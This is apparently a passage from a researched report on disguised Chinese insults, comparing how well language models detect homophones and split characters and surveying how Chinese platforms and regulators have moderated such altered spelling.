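| Model | Misses (of 250) | False alarms (of 250) | F1 |
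|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o with pinyin | 125 | 9 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 | 37 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with pinyin | 105 | 39 | 0.668 |

With the pinyin prompt, GPT-4o caught 16 more offensive posts and raised three more false alarms. The low number of false alarms is encouraging because the harmless posts in this collection contain a lot of wordplay. The improvement can't have come from a warning that posts might contain homophones, because only the standard prompt included one.

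The result fits *Phun-Bench*'s earlier finding that models have learned how characters sound but often don't use that knowledge unless the pronunciation is spelled out. Even so, GPT-4o missed half of the offensive posts. Pinyin also doesn't help with split characters.

Simply warning a model about altered characters has a smaller effect. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang and colleagues compared their standard prompt with one that listed common tricks, including homophones, split characters and symbols from other scripts. The longer prompt also stated that disguised writing is not a violation in itself. These are the average shares of correct decisions that the models kept after the characters had been altered:

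| Input and alteration | Standard prompt | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Text, character splitting | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Text, cross-script substitution | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Image, character splitting | 78.1% | 79.6% |
| Image, cross-script substitution | 80.7% | 81.7% |

The warning may have added so little because the standard prompt already included a note that the text might be noisy or malformed and an instruction to recover the intended message. Unlike pinyin, the warning also gives the model no new information about a particular post.

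### Overcorrection

Training a model on disguised words can make it flag harmless posts, an effect known as overcorrection. Yang and colleagues observed this after they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (continued its training) on 10, 20 or 40 examples from CNTP, going through the examples three times.

| Training | Split characters detected | Pinyin initials detected | Emoji detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
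| None | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| 20 examples | 97.9% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 32.8% |
| 40 examples | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

With only ten examples, the model caught nearly every disguised insult, but it also flagged almost a third of the harmless posts. In one of these, the writer admired someone for running five kilometres a day and joked that their own legs would break. The model treated the mention of broken legs and an emoji for "awesome" as offensive.

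The model seems to have become more likely to label any post toxic. It can't just have learned to associate split characters with toxicity, because the harmless posts in this test contained no software-made disguises. All the disguised posts in CNTP are toxic, and if the ten examples were toxic too, none of them showed the model when to answer "harmless".

The mix of training examples probably matters. Just over half of Wu and colleagues' 10,000 altered posts were offensive, and they also trained BERT on thousands of ordinary posts. Its precision on ordinary posts was then 73.4%, slightly higher than the 72.3% it reached when trained without the homophones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets might improve their results.

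Abuse is much rarer on a real platform than in these tests, so the rate of false alarms matters more there. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts are toxic, that the writers of all 100 have split the characters of their insults, and that GPT-4o-mini performs as it did on CNTP. The fine-tuned model would catch about 98 of the 100, which is 39 more than before fine-tuning. But it would also wrongly flag 30.6% of the 9,900 harmless posts, or about 3,028, compared with 268 before. That is about 70 more false alarms for each additional toxic post caught.

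| Method | Toxic posts caught | Toxic posts missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 59 | 41 | 268 | 18% |
| Fine-tuned on ten examples | 98 | 2 | 3,028 | 3% |
| Examples in the prompt | 87 | 13 | 395 | 18% |
| Prompt with steps for restoring words | 97 | 3 | 312 | 24% |

The last two rows show Yang and colleagues' results without changing the model. For the first, they put ten disguised posts of each type into the prompt, each with a label and a short explanation. Detection of split characters rose from 59.0% to 87.1%, while false alarms rose only from 2.7% to 4.0%. DeepSeek-V3 also improved, from 56.0% to 81.8%, with little change in false alarms (2.2% to 2.5%). For the second, they told GPT-4o-mini to restore disguised words before judging the post, which worked even better.

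However, the models often reached the right verdict after misreading the text. Native speakers checked some of the answers GPT-4o-mini produced after it was given the examples. It had misinterpreted the disguise in 73% of the answers involving split characters, 60% of those involving initials and 30% of those involving emoji. The percentages suggest samples of only about 30 answers for each type. In one post comparing a man to a monkey, the writer had split 猴 (hóu, "monkey") into 犭侯. The model restored it as 狗 (gǒu, "dog") and still flagged the post.

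That misreading did no harm, because both comparisons are insulting. But a reviewer who relied on the model's explanation would be looking at the wrong word, and a user who appealed would have good reason to object. The same kind of guess could make the model read a harmless joke as an insult. CNTP can't show how often this would happen, because its software disguised only the toxic posts.

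## How platforms and regulators have responded

Chinese platforms respond to disguised words in four main ways. They add known spellings to a keyword filter, improve the software that recognizes new ones, ask users to report what the software misses, and restrict irregular spelling. Few of these measures target only insults, and platforms mostly present them as measures against harmful content in general. Since 2024, regulators have also justified them as a way to protect children and standard Chinese.

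### How "paratrooper" became an insult

On 3 September 2021, the search company Baidu banned a coarse word for an idiot, often shortened to "sb", from its forum site Tieba. Users called each other 伞兵 (sǎnbīng, "paratrooper") instead, because the two words sound similar. According to China Digital Times' *Netizens Force Baidu to Make Verbal Prisoner Exchange Set Dumbasses Free* (2021), the state news agency Xinhua declared that paratroopers deserved respect and recounted their history from their first jump in 1950 to the 2021 floods in Zhengzhou. On 6 September, Baidu allowed the original insult again.

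Adding 伞兵 to Baidu's list would also have caught posts about real paratroopers. As Rest of World's *How Chinese citizens use puns to get past internet censors* (2022) explains, the company knew what users meant but couldn't ban a word that honoured the military, so it left the posts up. Software that compares pronunciations might not have helped either. C2TU's homophone rule, for example, doesn't link 伞 (sǎn) with shǎ or 兵 (bīng) with bī, the syllables of the insult.

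Global Times reported in *Chinese authorities target use of homonyms for online abuse* (2021) that *People's Daily*, the state broadcaster CCTV and the website of the Communist Youth League criticized the pun on 6 September. The Youth League explained that algorithms block the cruder words, so some users replace them with homonyms. It added that it did not object to inventive language, but that people should avoid abuse. A hashtag on the subject drew 390 million views on Weibo and probably introduced many people to the pun.

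Three days is a short time for a new joke to reach the national press, so some users had probably called each other paratroopers before the ban. China Digital Times inferred Baidu's motive for lifting the ban largely from the timing. The pun seems to have outlasted the ban that made it useful, since Rest of World included it in its guide to online slang the following year.

### Adding known spellings to the list

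The best-documented lists of altered spellings are political. By 2014, the researcher Jason Q. Ng had found 64 censored terms related to the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, according to What's on Weibo's *Weibo Vows to Crack Down on Homophones and ‘Misspelled’ Words*. They included 陆肆 (lùsì) and liu四, which both sound like 六四 (liùsì, "six four"), the date of the massacre.

Moderators at Xiaohongshu found 546 nicknames for China's leader, Xi Jinping, in two months, or about nine a day. The figure comes from a leak covered in a China Digital Times report, which Language Log's *Typos as a means for circumventing censorship* reproduces. Ten of the published entries are variants of one rude nickname, each with a different "xi" character in place of the surname 习 (xí). A filter that compared pinyin could have covered all ten with one entry.

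Blocking a substitute can also push users towards something harder to recognize. The sociolinguist Xuan Wang told Rest of World that after censors banned 河蟹 ("river crab"), a pun on 和谐 ("harmonious"), some people wrote "fish" or the names of other seafood. "Fish" neither sounds nor looks like 和谐, so only readers who know the story can follow it. If users disguised an insult this heavily, its target might no longer understand it, so the platform would have achieved something by blocking the earlier version.

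Longer blocklists also catch more ordinary text. Liu Lipeng, a former Weibo censor, gave the example of 躺平 (tǎngpíng, "lying flat") in Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language*. Young people use it to mean opting out of the competition for jobs and status, but it is hard to delete because it is also the normal expression for lying down. Blocked words can also puzzle users. The Language Log post describes students who thought they had found a bug in the messaging service WeChat, but had triggered the filter with an insult for Xi that they had never heard of.

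### Weibo's promise of a better model

On 13 July 2022, Weibo announced a campaign against using homophones, variants and other "misspelled words" to spread harmful information. According to a translation by What's on Weibo, the company promised to search for such posts more actively, to refine its "keyword identification model" and to offer incentives for using standard characters. It also asked users to report violations. The announcement drew more than 180 million views.

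Bilibili announced a similar campaign at about the same time. It said it aimed to standardize Chinese characters and spread traditional culture, according to La Prensa Latina's *Chinese social networks crack down on tricks used to circumvent censorship*. Douyin also published language rules that month, as the Chinese newspaper 海峡都市报 (2023) later reported.

Weibo did not explain how the improved model would work. It could be anything from a longer word list to a trained classifier. The company also gave no figures for how many altered words it already caught. Its notice did not mention politics, but depositors who couldn't withdraw their money from four rural banks in Henan province had been protesting, and Weibo users were writing 荷兰 (Hélán, "the Netherlands") for 河南 (Hénán). Qu points out in *Weibo vows to regulate homonyms, ‘misspelt’ words* that this swap imitates a southern accent that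 confuses n with l. Users also called the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, "Amsterdam" and the deposits "tulips".

In Radio Free Asia's *China's Weibo bans sound-alike expressions used to evade censorship of banned words*, political analyst Wu Zuolai gave the Henan protests, the lockdown in Shanghai and the approaching Communist Party congress as likely reasons for the campaign. The timing supports him, but politics can't be the whole explanation, because people also used altered spellings to advertise loans and pornography. It was unclear whether Weibo would act against initials, which people often use for insults.

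Zhao found that Douyin's officials claimed to be able to moderate sensitive words even after users alter them. In a somewhat more specific notice in August 2026, the company said it had improved the large model that detects sexual and vulgar content, partly to deal with "symbol variants", and was searching for new code words with a sexual meaning. Neither claim comes with a miss rate or a false-alarm rate.

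### Asking users to report

User reports have an advantage because people read most disguised words far better than software does. Someone who sees 你真辣鸡 ("you're really spicy chicken") in reply to their own post understands the insult and knows what quarrel led to it. Weibo asked for reports in a 2022 notice, as did the government in its 2024 language campaign. Douyin's 2026 notices included a hotline number and an email address.

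User reports catch a disguised insult only after someone has read it. A reviewer must then judge each report, since the reader may have misunderstood the word or may simply dislike the writer. Reviewers can add confirmed new spellings to the software's word list or its next set of training examples to improve detection. The platforms' notices do not separate what users reported from what software found, so the number of disguised words found through reports is unknown.

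### Restricting the spelling itself

Weibo's notice covered only misspellings that spread harmful information, so its wording still allowed harmless puns. Other measures restrict unusual writing regardless of its meaning. Shortly before Weibo's announcement, one of the main internet regulators prohibited homophones and misspellings in usernames, according to Rest of World.

Censors also once banned the Cyrillic symbol used in chrysanthemum script (菊花文, júhuā wén). Writers insert the symbol between characters, where it appears as a ring of small marks. People can still read the text, but the added symbols break up the strings that a keyword filter looks for. The symbol is no longer banned, and some users think this means the trick has stopped working. They may be right, since a filter can easily delete the symbol before it searches.

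The broadest measure came on 11 October 2024, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Education announced a campaign to standardize language online. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces the announcement. The campaign had three main targets:

- distorting the sound, form or meaning of words
- making up online jargon and "bad memes"
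- overusing obscure expressions

The first target covers nearly every method of disguising a word. 辣鸡 distorts the sound of 垃圾, 土立土及 distorts its form, and a skull emoji for 杀 ("kill") relies on meaning. The regulators did not limit it to abusive words or to attempts to avoid a filter. According to Taipei Times (2024), state media suggested that the campaign would also cover innocent jokes such as 雨女无瓜 (yǔ nǚ wú guā, "rainy girl without melons"), a comic pronunciation of 与你无关 (yǔ nǐ wúguān, "none of your business").

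The regulators' campaign concentrated on trending lists, home pages and recommended content, where platforms decide what to show. Insults deep in comment threads were not the main concern. Jiang (2024) reported in *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* that the stated aim was to create a healthy environment for minors. The regulators told local authorities to focus on protecting the rights of minors and other special groups. The announcement set no penalties for individual users.

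The education ministry also told schools that month to discourage the improper use of homophones in formal writing and in public. The ministry was addressing pupils' writing in general, so it treated these spellings as a language problem rather than a way to evade moderation.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Regulators added further rules on 26 December 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration published a "negative list" of 13 kinds of conduct barred for influencers (Xu, 2025, *Influencers barred from vulgar, false, or harmful content*). The list bars them from spreading vulgar content, including the deliberate misuse of language (Xu, 2026, *Curbs put on influencers' behaviors*). This comes close to a ban on altered spelling, but it applies only to people with large followings.

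In January 2026, China Daily reported that eight government departments had issued rules dividing online content that could harm minors into four categories. The rules, which took effect on 1 March, cover bad internet language, sexual innuendo, and videos that promote smoking or drinking. Platforms must not recommend such material to minors.

Another set of rules, for the agencies that manage content creators, followed on 29 May. The rules took effect on 1 September, according to USITO's *CAC & Four Other Ministries Jointly Released Provisions*. They prohibit 11 kinds of activity. The examples in the trade publication Net Influencer include inventing topics to confuse the public and reviving old news misleadingly, but none concerns altered spelling.

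The databases required by the 2022 algorithm rules and the draft law on online violence may matter more for abuse between ordinary users. Such a database could store 辣鸡 beside 垃圾, or store only 垃圾 and rely on software to identify variants.

### Douyin's enforcement figures

Douyin has published the most detailed recent figures. In June 2025, it issued a notice on jargon and bad memes, mentioned in *烂梗“侵”校园，如何管* (2025), a newspaper feature about crude memes in schools. Its notices of August and September 2026 then gave numbers for several kinds of banned content:

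| Content | Period | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual and vulgar posts | Two weeks | 209,000 posts and 78,000 accounts |
| Livestreams that hinted at sex through symbols | Not given | 2,771 accounts lost livestreaming rights |
| Promotion of tobacco | One month | 5,368 accounts |
| Livestreams harming wildlife, such as illegal hunting | One month | 1,450 hosts lost livestreaming rights |
| Illegal sales of medicine | One month | 28,000 comments |
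| Paid services to change a person's luck | "Recently" | 821 accounts |

Douyin says some users relied on homophones and code words. One group showed cigarettes in posts about daily life, then used veiled hints to lead customers to another service, where it sold counterfeits. Police took action against 11 people in May. Hunters described their broadcasts as outdoor exploration at night, used code words and switched the picture when necessary.

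The table counts banned content whether or not its spelling was altered, so an account that openly advertised cigarettes would appear in the same row as one that used a homophone. No row covers insults, so the figures don't measure how often Douyin acts against disguised toxic words. They do show that the company treats an altered spelling mainly as a way of hiding another offence. Penalties range from removing a post to closing the account, and Douyin reports suspected crimes to the authorities.

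### The case for the measures

The simplest argument for moderating disguised insults is that the target still understands them. If a platform forbids users to call each other rubbish, it makes little sense to let them do so with a picture of a spicy chicken. The Youth League made much the same point about 伞兵.

Supporters of the 2024 campaign focused more on children. In a commentary published that November, a public employee writing as 木须虫 (Mùxūchóng) argued that pupils often can't judge which expressions belong online and which belong in standard Chinese. The writer also warned that crude memes could encourage bullying at school, but gave no evidence of how often this happens. Cui Yuzhen, an expert quoted by 海峡都市报, agreed that children who get used to online language may find it harder to write for other settings, but cautioned against exaggerating the effect.

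Educators who support the campaign don't necessarily want to ban all wordplay. Liu Guangtao, who runs a primary school in Xi'an, defended phrases such as "city不city" (roughly, "is it cosmopolitan or not?") as products of their time that can enrich the language. The newspaper feature that quotes him also recommends classic books and language games for pupils.

Some users complain that altered text is tiresome to read. When Weibo announced its campaign in 2022, one commenter called such messages "really cumbersome", and another objected to commercial accounts that use the tricks to confuse people. The reading experiments described earlier give some support to the complaint about readability, although the delays were short.

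### The objections

PEN International, a writers' association, objected to the language campaign on 24 October 2024. It argued that restricting wordplay undermines freedom of expression and damages a long tradition. Puns are central to crosstalk (相声, xiàngsheng), a form of comic dialogue, and families eat fish at the New Year because 鱼 (yú, "fish") sounds like 余 (yú, "surplus"). PEN also pointed out that people use homophones to discuss subjects that the government has made risky to mention directly.

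Many Chinese users complained that censorship had produced the odd spellings. When the news site The Paper posted about the campaign on Weibo, one user replied that people turn to homophones because there are too many sensitive words. Another suggested that the platforms publish their lists of blocked words first. China Digital Times, which translated a selection of the comments, reported that by 14 October they were being filtered and many had disappeared. In one deleted comment, a user complained about television subtitles that put the word "dying" in quotation marks even in "dying of laughter".

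Users say they alter words to avoid censorship, which is a convincing explanation for much of the practice. The Youth League, which is not a critic of censorship, gave the same explanation for 伞兵. Zhao's film narrators also altered words because they expected trouble from a filter. But censorship doesn't explain every odd spelling. People write 李姐 ("Sister Li") for 理解 ("understand") because it amuses them, and platforms have no obvious reason to block 理解.

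Removing the ban also does nothing to stop the abuse. When Baidu unblocked the insult, users no longer needed to write "paratrooper", but they could go back to calling each other idiots in plain Chinese. A platform could instead lift restrictions on ordinary words such as "kill" and "money" and keep those on insults. That would address many of the complaints under The Paper's post without leaving the targets of abuse worse off.

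Publishing the word lists would show writers which harmless words they could safely use, but it would also show abusers which spellings to avoid. Zhao recommends clearer policies and better-calibrated filters, and doubts that teaching people about correct language will help while the government still restricts what they can say. Douyin has made its policies somewhat clearer by giving its sellers lists of permitted and forbidden expressions, including examples of altered spellings to avoid, and by running a public website about its algorithms and procedures.

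Liu, the former censor, suggested that the 2024 campaign had a political purpose. He thought officials feared they would one day no longer understand what young people were writing, and that blocking slang would leave only the government's own terms. The announcement states no such purpose, but it also doesn't exempt political speech or harmless humour from the category of "obscure expressions". Critics therefore have good reason to worry about how censors will use it, even if the concern for children is sincere.

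### From insults to political words

Tools that find disguised insults can be adapted to find disguised political speech with very little work. Ma and colleagues gave their restoration program, C2TU, a list of toxic words, but none of its steps depends on the words being toxic. An operator could replace the list with political terms and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

Suppose an operator had added 河南 ("Henan") to the list in July 2022. The comparison with 荷兰 ("the Netherlands") would go as follows:

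1. 荷 and 河 are both pronounced hé, so they have an edge in the homophone graph.
2. 兰 (lán) and 南 (nán) also have an edge, because the graph treats n and l as the same.
3. The language model compares the sentence with "Netherlands" to the same sentence with "Henan", and the program keeps the more probable one.

"Henan" would probably be the best fit in a post about rural banks and angry depositors. The graph would also match 正腐 (zhèngfǔ, roughly "rotten government") with 政府 (zhèngfǔ, "government"), and 河蟹 ("river crab") with 和谐 ("harmonious").

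The method would have more trouble with the question Qu quotes about the Netherlands' Amsterdam bank. "Amsterdam" sounds nothing like "Zhengzhou", so the program would leave it unchanged, and having "Amsterdam" in the sentence makes "Netherlands" more probable than "Henan". Users happened to make the joke harder to restore by extending it. A large language model trained on text about the protests might still recover the intended meaning.

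A detection tool's licence could forbid political uses, but it wouldn't stop people who ignored it. A platform could also build a similar tool from a pronunciation table, an open language model and its own word list. Since Chinese platforms already use the same systems to moderate abuse and political content, a separate list for abuse that outsiders could inspect would be a more effective limit, but the platforms have so far avoided that degree of openness.

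A table of similar-sounding characters is as useful to people trying to evade censorship as it is to censors. In Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues' test on Weibo, this knowledge helped people evade censorship.

### Evidence on whether evasion has fallen

There is little evidence that any of these measures has reduced evasion. The most promising figure comes from Douyin's 2024 governance report, which claimed a 63% fall in the number of times users saw improper speech, according to 环球网's *抖音发布2024治理报告* ("Douyin publishes its 2024 governance report"). If that is accurate, users may well have seen less abuse. But Douyin can count only the speech it recognizes, so successful disguises would also lower the total.

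In a hypothetical year, users see 100 million insults, all in plain spelling, and Douyin recognizes every one. The next year, it blocks 33 million, and the writers of another 30 million switch to spellings that its software misses. Douyin's count would fall by 63%, to 37 million, although users still saw 67 million. The real figures may be very different, but the published percentage doesn't rule this out.

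Counts of penalized accounts have a similar weakness. If Douyin acted against twice as many accounts next year, that could mean more people were breaking the rules, its software had improved or it had assigned more staff.

Zhao's captions offer some evidence that the practice persisted after 2022. Most of the channels used altered words, and nearly three-quarters of all the channels had opened on YouTube in 2024 or later. By then, Weibo, Bilibili and Douyin had announced measures against irregular spelling, and Douyin had told ordinary creators that many alterations were unnecessary. But creators were reposting videos from other sites, so some of the videos may have been older. Zhao didn't measure how often the same creators altered words before and after the announcements, so the rate could have fallen from a higher level.

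Wang, the sociolinguist, told Rest of World in 2022 that fully banning such language was "not realistic or tenable". The platforms' notices suggest she was right, since Douyin still described homophones and new symbol variants as a problem in the summer of 2026. Platforms can still reduce the use of such language. To measure the reduction, a platform could have people read random samples of comments from before and after a change in moderation and count the disguised insults its software missed.
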